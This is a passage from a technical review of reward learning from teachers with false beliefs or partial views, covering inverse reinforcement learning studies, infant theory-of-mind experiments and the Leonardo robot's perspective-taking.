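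Another way to break the tie is to start with tasks whose goals the learner knows. Suppose an engineer asks the owner to steer the robot to a dock on the right, and the owner presses "left" three times. If both beliefs about the keys started out equally likely, the odds are 729 to 1 that the owner thinks the keys are swapped. When the owner later presses "left" in a task with an unknown goal, the learner can give a probability of about 0.9 to the owner wanting the robot on the right. A learner that assumed the owner knew the keys would mistakenly give that probability to the left.

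### A walker, a closed shop and a temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds its assumptions into a detailed model of how people plan, which covers false beliefs and time inconsistency, where a person makes a plan and later abandons it. The value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1 / (1 + kd), where k is the discount rate, so a nearby temptation can outweigh a better reward further on. Only some of the simulated agents foresee their own inconsistency. The learner starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, all equally likely, and uses Bayes' rule to update them together from the agent's movements.

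In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café that passes a closed noodle shop and avoids a donut shop. The walker may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or may have wanted the café all along and taken the long way to avoid the donuts. The model keeps both explanations, and treats the walk as evidence of a taste for noodles only if the walker thought the noodle shop was open.

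A simplified calculation that ignores temptation shows how much the belief matters. Suppose a walker who likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open takes this route with probability 0.9, and everyone else takes it with probability 0.1. If the four combinations of taste and belief are equally likely initially, seeing the walker take the route raises the probability that they like noodles best from 0.5 to 0.83. Now suppose a camera shows that the walker read the "closed" sign before setting out. The route is then equally likely under either taste, so the probability stays at 0.5.

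Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with those of human judges. In one experiment, 31 people wrote explanations for one path and 40 for another. For both paths, the model's three leading explanations matched the people's, and both rankings placed false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency. In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, and 54% of the people thought it did. The margin of error was 7 points, so the human result is compatible with an even split.

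These experiments show that the model's conclusions are roughly as plausible as people's, but not that those conclusions are true, because the agents were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and called for standards other than human judgement.

### Learning how a user thinks the controls work

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used tasks with known goals to learn what a person believes about a system's dynamics, the rules by which actions change its state. They assumed people act almost optimally under the dynamics they imagine, even when their actions look clumsy under the real ones.

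The usual way to learn dynamics is to record what happened after each action. That doesn't work here, because the learner needs to know what the user expected to happen, and the records contain only what the user did. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, gets at the expectation through a quantity called Q, which is how good the user thinks an action a is in a state s:

Q(s, a) = expected value, under T, of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

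V(s) = ln(sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)))

T is the user's internal model, which gives the probability of each next state s′. R is the reward, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and V is how good the user thinks a state is. The user is again Boltzmann-rational, picking each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

Normally T is known and the learner looks for R. Reddy and colleagues turned this around:

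1. They recorded a user's actions in several tasks with known rewards.
2. They set up a separate Q for each task, and a single T for all of them, since the user has the same beliefs about the controls throughout.
3. They adjusted all of these to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the first equation differed.

In the remote-control example, suppose reaching the dock is worth 2.2 and everything else is worth 0. If T predicts that "left" moves the robot to the dock on the right, Q is 2.2 for "left" and 0 for "right", and the user presses "left" with probability 0.9. Repeated "left" presses therefore shift the estimate of T towards a model in which the keys are swapped.

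The algorithm needs several tasks because, with only one, an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target can explain whatever the user does. That model no longer fits once the user behaves differently for different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some real action could produce. This helped when a simulated user had the controls mixed up in the same way everywhere, but the effect varied when the mix-up changed from place to place.

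In another simulation, they used the learned T to infer unknown rewards from a user with scrambled controls on a 7-by-7 grid. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, failed when it assumed that the user knew the controls, but learned accurate rewards when it used the learned T. Estimating rewards and internal dynamics at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning T first and then the rewards, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

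### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then tested the idea on 12 people, aged 24 on average, who played the computer game Lunar Lander. The player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The flags could be in nine places, which gave the learner nine tasks with known goals.

After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The assistance used the internal model to work out where the player expected a key press to take the craft. It then took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Some people played the assisted rounds first, so Reddy and colleagues trained the model used to assist each person on earlier participants' unassisted rounds. They later checked that each person's own rounds produced the same model.

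The learned model had a slower game speed than the real game, as if players underestimated the forces on the craft. Players succeeded significantly more often with assistance and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated the game on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
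| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The difference for "my actions were carried out" was not statistically significant. This fits the theory, because players had few complaints about how the game registered their key presses but objected to how the craft then moved.

The results are good evidence that the internal model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what players believed. Assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Any assistance that slowed the craft might have helped, and the study had no condition that tested this. Players who knew the physics but reacted too slowly could also have looked as if they believed in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raised a related possibility, that people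 know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because planning is hard.

The cause of the player's mistakes may not matter much for reward learning, since a model that predicts the mistakes can correct for them. It matters more if the robot is meant to advise the player, because explaining the physics won't help someone whose mistakes come from slow reactions. The study also didn't test whether the method can infer what real people want. Every participant was trying to land between the flags, and the method inferred unknown rewards only in simulation.

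The method also assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed, and the internal models for the continuous tasks were small, with at most seven adjustable numbers. A belief about whether a cup broke behind the sofa also differs in kind from one about how a joystick works, because it concerns a single event and may never recur in a task with a known goal.

### Finding a blind spot from a pattern of errors

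A method closer to the sofa problem identifies features of the world that a person can't see. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) models a person who fills in these missing features with guesses. The person usually takes the action that would be best if the guesses were true, and sometimes acts at random. The observer knows the true state of the world, the best action in each state, and which of the person's actions were errors. From these it estimates both the person's blind spots and the amount of random error.

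They first tried this on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colours apart. With 100 recorded actions, the method gave a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer, that the agent saw the object's position but not its colour. It estimated the random error rate at 40%, when the true rate was 10%. Modelling random error still helped. When the agent made random errors 30% of the time, a version that allowed for only 1% accounted for the extra errors by inferring blind spots the agent didn't have.

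In a second test, people memorised a menu and prepared the dishes in a kitchen where nobody could tell the salt from the sugar. They also made ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting ingredients. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that the method could identify the errors that came from being unable to tell salt from sugar.

This approach is the reverse of reward learning, because the observer must already know the person's goal. As in Reddy and colleagues' method, a learner could first find the person's blind spot in a task with a known goal, then allow for it when the goal is unknown. For example, if the owner never notices white shards on the pale rug during a supervised clean-up, the learner should discount a later "good" as evidence about shards on that rug.

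### Wrong beliefs about what happens next

Teachers who choose between short recordings may also consider what will happen after the recording ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) showed that a learner can then separate the teachers' goals from their beliefs without any tasks with known goals, if the teachers choose in a certain way.

Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure as fast as possible. In recording A it takes one step left, away from the treasure, and in recording B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step has a reward of -1. The usual formula, which counts only the rewards within the recording, predicts that everyone prefers A because its total reward is higher. But people presumably care about how far the robot still has to go, and their estimate of that distance depends on what they believe about the grid. Suppose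 the treasure is at the right-hand edge, and one person mistakenly thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

| Person's belief | Recording | Steps shown | Further steps expected | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edges are walls | A | 1 | 6 | −7 |
| The edges are walls | B | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| The grid wraps round | A | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| The grid wraps round | B | 2 | 3 | −5 |

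The first person chooses B and the second chooses A, although both want the same thing. Marklund and Van Roy call the total score the bootstrapped return. It is the sum of the rewards in the recording plus V, the person's estimate of the rewards still to come from the final state. The learner fits the rewards and V separately, so a false belief about the grid affects V but not the rewards. Pairs of recordings that end in the same state are especially informative, because V is then the same for both recordings and cancels out.

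Knox and colleagues had earlier proposed scoring each action by how it compared with the best action available. A learner that uses this score must assume that the person knows which action is best. If it sees the second person choose A, and knows that the edges are walls, it concludes that something valuable is on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that if a reward function and a V together reproduce all of a person's preferences between recordings, the reward function is correct. They assumed that some reward function represents what the person wants in the long run, that the person prefers whichever recording has the better imagined continuation, and that the starting point eventually stops mattering in the imagined future. The theorem holds even if the imagined future is completely wrong.

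This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the rule for scoring recordings is the sort of assumption they meant. If people use Knox and colleagues' score and have false beliefs, none of the methods that Marklund and Van Roy compared recovers the right rewards. If people ignore the future altogether, Marklund and Van Roy's method still works, since V can be zero everywhere.

They tested the method on two simulated people who disagreed about whether a 5-by-5 grid wrapped around. The learner recovered nearly the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 squares. It learned faster when both options in a choice ended in the same state.

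The method also assumes that people see everything within the recording. It can separate wishes from false beliefs about the future, but not from false beliefs about what has already happened, such as whether a cup broke off camera.

### The cost of a wrong model of the person

All of these methods rely on a model of how people turn wishes and beliefs into actions, and no such model is exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied the general question of how much these errors matter.

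A large error in the learner's model of a person can lead it to infer the wrong preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. When the learner had the correct model, its results varied somewhat with the kind of irrationality, but they got much worse when it assumed Boltzmann-rational choice for everyone. In one example, a shortsighted person on a grid looks no more than four steps ahead, sees only the reward at the bottom, and goes there. A learner that assumes the person also saw the reward at the top concludes that the top reward can't be much better. This is the same mistake as concluding that an owner doesn't care about a cup they never saw break.

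*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies smaller errors in the learner's model of the person. Hong and colleagues first proved that when actions can vary continuously, some pattern of human behaviour always differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and yet causes a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof assumes that the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to record, which is unlikely with real people.

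Under a further condition, they proved a more useful result:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. c measures how sharply the data favour some reward parameters over others. Roughly, the condition is that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues gave a simple navigation task in which this condition fails. Lang and colleagues' theorem on small errors in B is similarly reassuring for choices between recordings.

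For a person with false beliefs about dynamics, D is at most 2 × A × R × Δ / (1 − γ)², where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest difference between the person's beliefs and those the learner assumes. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, γ at 0.9 and Δ at only 0.01, the bound on D is 8. That is loose enough to allow a model that gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to something the person always does. So the formula guarantees very little in practice, though it shows that the error shrinks as the model of the person's beliefs improves.

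Their experiments were more encouraging. They collected games of Lunar Lander from 10 people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these people and treated it as the true human. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model that mixed ideal play with the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of the imitation grew. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

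The experiment required only one number, though, and Hong and colleagues assumed throughout that the data determine the reward uniquely. They set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### Whose beliefs are wrong?

Work from 2026 has extended this theory in two directions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* bounds the effect of the learner's false beliefs, not the teacher's. If the learner's model of the world were perfect, the belief error in the bounds would be zero, even if the teacher were badly misinformed.

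The paper's main condition depends on two overlaps. Let κ be the overlap between the next states that can follow from different current states, and let μ be the overlap between what the learner observes in different states. Both range from 0 to 1. The analysis combines them into a single number:

α = (1 − κ) × (4 − 3μ)

If α is below 1, the learner's average belief error stays below 1 / (1 − α) times the error that one step can add, because the world keeps changing in ways that make old mistakes irrelevant. With κ at 0.8 and μ at 0.5, α is 0.5, so the average error never exceeds twice what one step can add.

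A broken cup doesn't change in this way. Suppose a broken cup stays broken and an intact one breaks with probability 0.1 at each step. Then κ is at most 0.1, and α is below 1 only if μ is above about 0.96, a level at which the learner's observations give almost no information about the cup. The guarantee therefore mostly doesn't cover errors about lasting hidden damage, though these errors may still stay small because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. More comparisons by people shrink one part of the bound on the learned reward, but not the part that depends on the learner's model of the world.

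The other direction concerns teachers whose competence changes while the learner watches. Reddy and colleagues assumed that competence stays fixed, but someone practising with a lunar lander will probably improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the rewards of a person who is still learning to act well. They consider people whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, and people whose behaviour gradually approaches Boltzmann-rational choice. For each kind, they either prove that particular inference methods work or show that no such guarantee is possible.

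## Experiments on how people infer what others have seen

People often have to interpret signals that depend on what someone else saw, as learners do when they interpret a teacher's feedback. Psychologists can control what each person sees and then test whether people take those differences into account. They call the underlying ability theory of mind, which means attributing perceptions, beliefs and desires to others and using them to predict behaviour.

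### An excited request for one of three toys

An adult walks into a room, looks at a tray of three toys and says, "Oh, look! Look there!" She waves an arm towards the tray and asks an infant to give "it" to her. Her words and gesture don't show which toy she means, but the infant can work it out by assuming that people get excited about new things and remembering which toys the adult already knows.

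Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *How 14- and 18-Month-Olds Know What Others Have Experienced*, used this request to find out what infants count as knowing a toy. They tested 84 infants of each age, 28 in each of three conditions, which differed in how the adult encountered the first two toys. The adult then left, and the infant played with the third toy while she was away. When she came back and made her request, an infant choosing at random would pick the third toy one time in three.

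| How the adult encountered the first two toys | Choice of the third toy at 14 months | Choice of the third toy at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| She played with them together with the infant | Above chance | Above chance |
| She handled them alone while the infant watched | At chance | Above chance |
| She watched from a distance while the infant played with them | At chance | At chance |

In the bottom row, the adult stood about two metres away with a clear view, and an assistant told the infant, "She can see us." Infants of both ages failed in this case, although an engineer would probably start with it because it requires only a line of sight. Moll and Tomasello had found earlier that 18-month-olds couldn't tell which of two objects an adult was unable to see, and they note that no one had demonstrated this skill in children under two.

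Inattention doesn't explain the failures. The 14-month-olds looked at the adult 41.3% of the time when she handled the toys alone and only 9.8% when they played together, yet they succeeded only after playing together. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007), in *Fourteen-month-olds know what others experience only in joint engagement*, provide evidence against another explanation, that infants knew she had seen the toys but thought that watching had left her curious about them. Infants succeeded when they and the adult had only looked at the toys together. They failed when she had excitedly passed the toys back and forth with someone else, which should have satisfied her curiosity at least as well as looking at them together.

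The statistical evidence is modest. Each infant made one choice, and the one-tailed p-value was 0.046 for the 18-month-olds who had played with the adult.

Interpreting an adult's request also takes more than knowing what she has experienced. In *Fourteen-month-olds know what "We" have shared in a special way* (2008), infants responded to an ambiguous request by choosing an object they had shared with the adult in a special way rather than a new one. They chose it less often if a different adult asked, or if the adult had only experienced the objects alone. Infants therefore seem to combine what the adult has experienced with an assumption about what she is likely to be asking for. Cederborg and Oudeyer's learner likewise needs both an estimate of the teacher's world model and an interpretation hypothesis.

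### Pointing at the wrong box

In those studies the adult lacked an experience, but in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication* (Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra, 2010) the adult had a false belief. An experimenter put two unfamiliar objects in two boxes and left the room. A second experimenter crept out from behind a curtain, swapped the objects and hid again. The first experimenter returned, pointed at a closed box and said there was a "sefo" in it. She then opened both boxes without looking inside and asked the infant for the sefo.

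If she didn't know about the swap, she must have meant the object now in the other box. In a second condition she came back in time to watch the swap, so she meant the object in the box she pointed at.

| Wording | She missed the swap: infants who chose the other box | She saw the swap: infants who chose the box she pointed at |
|---|---|---|
| "Sefo" | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| "It" instead of "sefo" | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
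| "Do you know what's in here?" | 9 of 12 | Not tested |

In the first two experiments, the experimenter asked whether the infant remembered what she had put in the box. An infant could have answered that question literally, without considering her beliefs, so the third experiment used a different wording. Across the three experiments, 28 of the 36 infants chose the other box when the experimenter had missed the swap (p = 0.0004).

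Infants might still have used the rule that someone who didn't see an event will get it wrong. Southgate and colleagues doubt that this rule would have led infants to the right object. But there were only two boxes, so an infant who decided that the experimenter had the wrong one could have picked the other. A task with three or four boxes would show whether infants used this rule or understood what she believed.

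*Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* (Király, Oláh and Kovács, 2023) added a step that matters for reinterpreting old feedback. After the swap, some infants went to fetch the experimenter and found her looking into the test room through a one-way mirror. Others found her reading a book, with the mirror covered. When she later pointed at a box, 13 of the 15 infants who had seen her at the mirror chose that box, while 15 of the 17 who had seen her reading chose the other one.

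The infants at the mirror hadn't seen her watch the swap. They had to realise afterwards that she could have watched it, and reinterpret her request. A robot would likewise need to reinterpret a week of praise if it then discovered that someone in the armchair could see the broken cups in a hallway mirror.

This was easier in one direction than the other. In an earlier experiment by Király's group, the experimenter wore sunglasses during the swap, and children later tried them on. Three-year-olds who found that the glasses were opaque changed their interpretation of her request, but 18-month-olds didn't. Király and colleagues suggest that infants may not represent someone's belief while it matches their own, which would leave them nothing to revise.

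### Which infant findings replicate

Psychologists disagree about how reliable these results are. Király and colleagues had replicated the original effect before, and did so again in the 2023 study, where 14 of 16 infants who stayed in the test room chose the other box. However, they cite two other groups that failed to replicate it.

The replication record is worse for tasks that measure where children look. In a 2007 study of 20 children, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance at the place where a person with a false belief would reach for a ball. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 children, with two of the original authors taking part, and found no such effect. Only about half of the children looked at the right place even when they didn't need to consider the person's belief, so the task may not measure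 belief tracking at all.

ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant study, started with knowledge and ignorance rather than the harder case of false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people look differently when someone knows where an object is than when that person doesn't know. The 703 adults did. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, didn't show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies could anticipate simple goal-directed actions. The paper leaves open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to reveal it.

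More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of ManyBabies projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They conclude that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the limitations of the methods.

The claim that children under two represent false beliefs therefore rests on small samples and a mixed record. Moll and Meltzoff more cautiously propose that one-year-olds can share a perspective with someone without yet knowing anything about perspectives. According to *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), children can typically reason about mental states in words from about age four. Engineers who want to know whether such inference is possible can rely on the much stronger evidence from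 older children and adults.

### Excusing a mistake

An informant who was wrong because they couldn't see deserves more trust later than one who was wrong despite having a clear view.

Toddlers seem to separate a person's intentions from the results. Woo (2022) found in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* that they favoured agents who meant to help, even when the help failed because the agent had a false belief about where a toy was. But this is evidence about whom toddlers like, and they might like someone without trusting what that person tells them.

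A 2012 model of trust by Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors infers an informant's knowledge and intentions together, according to *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017).

A small example shows why it helps to infer what an informant saw and whether they mean to help at the same time. Suppose a toy is in one of two boxes, and an informant tells a child which one. The informant is helpful with probability 0.8 and otherwise wants to mislead. If the informant saw the toy go in, they name the right box with probability 0.9 if helpful and 0.1 if misleading. If they didn't see, they guess. The informant names the wrong box, and next time the child can tell that the informant has a clear view.

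| What the child knows about the first answer | Probability that the informant is helpful | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The informant saw the toy go in | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| There was an even chance that the informant saw | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The informant was wearing a blindfold | 0.80 | 0.74 |

In the top row the child should choose the box the informant doesn't name, and in the bottom row the child should follow the advice. A child who only counted mistakes would treat both informants the same.

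### The student and the food trucks

Baker and colleagues point out that earlier models of this kind couldn't jointly reason about what someone sees, believes and wants. They built one that can, and compared its inferences with adults' judgements.

In the first experiment, participants watched a small triangle move around a map. The triangle represented a student looking for lunch on a campus where up to two of three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) could be parked. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck from the office, but a building hides the other parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

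Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, even though there is no Mexican truck in the scene. There are six ways to rank three trucks. Walking past the Korean truck rules out the two rankings that put it first. Leaving the Lebanese truck for the Korean one rules out the three that put Lebanese above Korean. That leaves Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese last. The student must also have thought that the Mexican truck might be behind the building. If the student acts sensibly, two changes of direction are enough to reveal a full set of preferences and a false belief.

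The model of Baker and colleagues makes the same inference with probabilities. For a single action, it multiplies four terms:

P(mind and world | action) ∝ P(percept | world) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(action | new belief, desires) × P(old belief, desires, world)

The first term describes what the student sees, which is everything in their line of sight. The second updates the student's belief by Bayes' rule. The third is Boltzmann-rational choice, with a small penalty for every step walked. The fourth is what the observer assumes before the student moves. The first two terms correspond to Cederborg and Oudeyer's V (from world to belief), and the third to their Ω (from belief to signal).

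Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the participants' average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The last column is for a second experiment, in which participants inferred where some food carts were.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
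|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Weighted cues from the student's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row shows a model built on the same assumption as ordinary reward learning, that the person sees everything, so it can't predict what people say about false beliefs. It is also worse at predicting what they say about desires, because without a false belief there is no sensible reason for the detour.

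The fourth model associates movement towards a truck with wanting that truck and believing that it is there, without representing a mind. It matched the full model on beliefs, so this part of the experiment doesn't show that people reason about minds. However, its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside each, and it needed ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. It was also the worst of the four models on desires.

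### Inferring a world from someone else's walk

In the second experiment, three carts selling Afghan, Burmese and Colombian food stood at the north, west and east ends of a building. Only the walker, not the participants, could see which cart was where and which were open. Participants knew that the walker liked Afghan food best and Colombian least, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The six possible arrangements of the carts and four combinations of open and closed gave 24 possible worlds.

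In one scenario the walker looks north, goes far enough to see the west cart, then returns and eats at the north one. Participants overwhelmingly put the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan in the west and the Colombian in the east, as did the model. The reasoning goes like this:

- The walker left the north cart at first, so it wasn't an open Afghan cart.
- The walker came back to it without checking the east, so nothing better could have been there.
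- The north cart must therefore be Burmese and open. If it were Colombian, either of the other two could have been open in the east.
- The Afghan cart must be in the west and closed. If it were in the east, the walker would have gone to look.

Participants thus inferred the position of a cart that neither they nor the walker had seen. Across 19 paths, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average judgements of 176 people recruited online. Predictions from the movement cues reached only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. This result is the best evidence in the study that people use a model of the walker's mind, because no question mentioned beliefs or desires.

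A learner could use the same reasoning when the teacher has the better view. If an owner looks behind the sofa and comes back with a dustpan, a robot can infer that something broke there before the owner gives any feedback.

People can also interpret emotional reactions, which are usually closer to feedback than a walk is. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether agents had wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and showed participants the agents' emotional reactions. In every condition, participants correctly inferred what the agents had wanted.

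### From food trucks to technical work

These tasks make it unusually easy to work out what the person can see. In the first food-truck experiment, the screen marked the area that the student could see and updated it at every step. Nobody can mark what an evaluator understood of a long computer log in this way, because that depends on what the evaluator read, remembered and knew how to interpret. None of the experiments varied expertise.

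A software project also has too many possible states for anyone to list, while three carts allow only 24 worlds. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that exact planning under a limited view is intractable in general, but note that approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. They suggest that people may alternate between estimating beliefs and estimating desires instead of considering every combination. They didn't test whether people do this, or whether people's judgements stay as good when the problem grows.

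The inferences also depend on the walker acting rationally. Baker and colleagues excluded five scenarios from their analysis because a rational agent could not have produced them. They think people plan fairly well when walking to food, so assuming rationality may give correct answers there. But people may make the same assumption in situations where others plan badly. A machine that copied human judgements about minds would then copy that mistake, and a high correlation with those judgements wouldn't reveal it.

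Adults also don't always use their ability to infer what others know. *Why Is Theory of Mind Important for Referential Communication?* describes evidence that they often ignore what a speaker knows when they interpret a message, and attributes some failures to the effort of keeping several pieces of information in mind at once. A long technical task requires more of this effort than the scenario with two food trucks.

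## Robots that track the teacher's view while learning

In most of the experiments on people, the researchers controlled what each person could see. A robot has to use its sensors to work out what its teacher can see during the lesson. Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab, did so by keeping two sets of beliefs, one about the world and one about what its teacher believed. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes how Leonardo used them to learn from a teacher who couldn't see everything on the table.

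### Running the same system twice

Leonardo had one stereo camera behind its head to detect people and another overhead to detect objects and pointing hands. Its software turned the readings into beliefs in three steps:

1. A set of classifiers examines each reading. Each classifier returns two numbers from 0 to 1, one for how well the reading matches its category and one for its confidence. The software keeps a result if the product of the two exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5.
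2. The software groups readings that probably come from the same object, mainly because they are close together.
3. It merges each group into the robot's existing belief about that object, which includes a history of the object's properties, and discards beliefs that have gone stale.

For example, the cameras might detect a red, a green and a blue button, plus one light at the red button's position and another at the blue button's. These five readings become three beliefs: the red button is on, the green one is off and the blue one is on.

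Leonardo modeled the teacher by running a second copy of this system. For this copy, it dropped the sensor readings of anything the teacher couldn't see and converted the rest to the teacher's point of view. An object counted as visible if it lay inside a cone based on the teacher's position and orientation and was not behind a barrier the robot knew about. These rules are a hand-written version of the map from sensor readings to the teacher's world model.

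Leonardo's model of the teacher has its own memory, so it can represent a belief that is out of date. Suppose the teacher sees that a button is on, and the robot then moves the button behind a barrier, where it turns off. Leonardo's own belief changes to "off", but its model of the teacher gets no new reading and still has the button as "on". If Leonardo used the simpler method of labeling each of its own beliefs as visible or hidden to the teacher, it could tell that the teacher can't see the button, but not that the teacher is wrong about it.

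Leonardo then learned the task from both sets of beliefs. It compared the beliefs at the start and end of a demonstration, treated the changes as possible goals, and generated rules of varying generality. It scored each rule h as follows:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(examples | h) × P(h)

P(examples | h) is the share of the demonstrations that are consistent with the rule, and P(h) favours more specific rules.

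### Four buttons and two barriers

In the main demonstration, a teacher wanted Leonardo to learn to turn on all the buttons. One button was red, one was green and two were blue. Barriers hid both blue buttons from the teacher but not from Leonardo.

The teacher began by turning on the green button. Under both sets of beliefs, the most specific rule was to turn on that particular button. "Turn on every button" was also possible under the teacher's beliefs. It didn't fit Leonardo's own beliefs, because the robot could see that the blue buttons were still off. Leonardo tried the task by pressing the green button, and the teacher said "Not quite" and gave a second demonstration. The two sets of beliefs now led to different rules:

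| Beliefs used to interpret the demonstrations | Best rule |
|---|---|
| The teacher's | Turn on every button |
| Leonardo's own | Turn on the buttons that we can both see |

The second rule describes the teacher's actions perfectly, but it would leave two buttons off for a teacher who wanted them all on. The teacher would have no reason to complain while the barriers were in place.

Leonardo worked out that the first rule would require it to change the two blue buttons as well. It pointed to one of them and gave the teacher a questioning look, which it was programmed to repeat every 45 seconds until the teacher said yes or no. The teacher took down the barrier and confirmed that the blue buttons were part of the task. If the teacher had said no, Leonardo would have adopted the rule based on its own beliefs.

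Asking makes sense because a teacher who can't see an object may still know about it. A teacher who put up the barriers might know that the blue buttons are there and want them off. Leonardo would miss this because it built its model of the teacher only from what its own sensors had detected. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but Breazeal and colleagues report no success rates.

### People and the robot on the same tasks

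*Perspective Taking* (Berlin, Gray and colleagues, 2006) compared Leonardo with 41 people on four ambiguous tasks with foam blocks. Twenty watched demonstrations by a teacher who sat opposite them, then did the task with new blocks. The other 21 saw photographs of the same demonstrations without the teacher and chose the best match from a set of images.

In the first task, the teacher put pegs into the holes of all the square blocks except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher. In the second, the teacher marked the red and green blocks on the teacher's side of the table. These were also the only blocks with certain shapes, so a rule about shape fit the demonstration too. In the last two tasks, the teacher made a row of figures that looked like buildings and spelled the word "LiT" to read correctly from the teacher's side. Participants could either rotate the result so that it looked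 to them as it had to the teacher, or copy exactly what they saw.

The following counts are from Berlin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Embodied Teacher* (2008). People who don't appear in a row followed some other rule.

| Task | Rule from the teacher's perspective | Rule from the learner's perspective | Teacher present: people who chose each | Photographs: people who chose each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
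| Pegs | Fill all the holes | Fill all but the blue one | 6 and 1 | 1 and 12 |
| Markers | Mark red and green blocks | Mark certain shapes | 16 and 0 | 7 and 12 |
| Figures | Rotate | Copy as seen | 12 and 8 | 0 and 21 |
| "LiT" | Rotate | Copy as seen | 14 and 6 | 0 and 21 |

On every task, Leonardo learned the rule in the second column when it used perspective-taking and the rule in the third column when it didn't. Each rule was also the most popular among the people in the corresponding group.

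The scoring formula explains the result for the pegs. Under Leonardo's own beliefs, "fill all the holes" fits neither demonstration, because a blue block stays empty in both, while "fill all but the blue one" fits both. The teacher's beliefs don't include the hidden block, so "fill all the holes" also fits both demonstrations. This version of the system preferred rules that covered broad classes of objects, and it accepted the rule based on the teacher's beliefs without asking.

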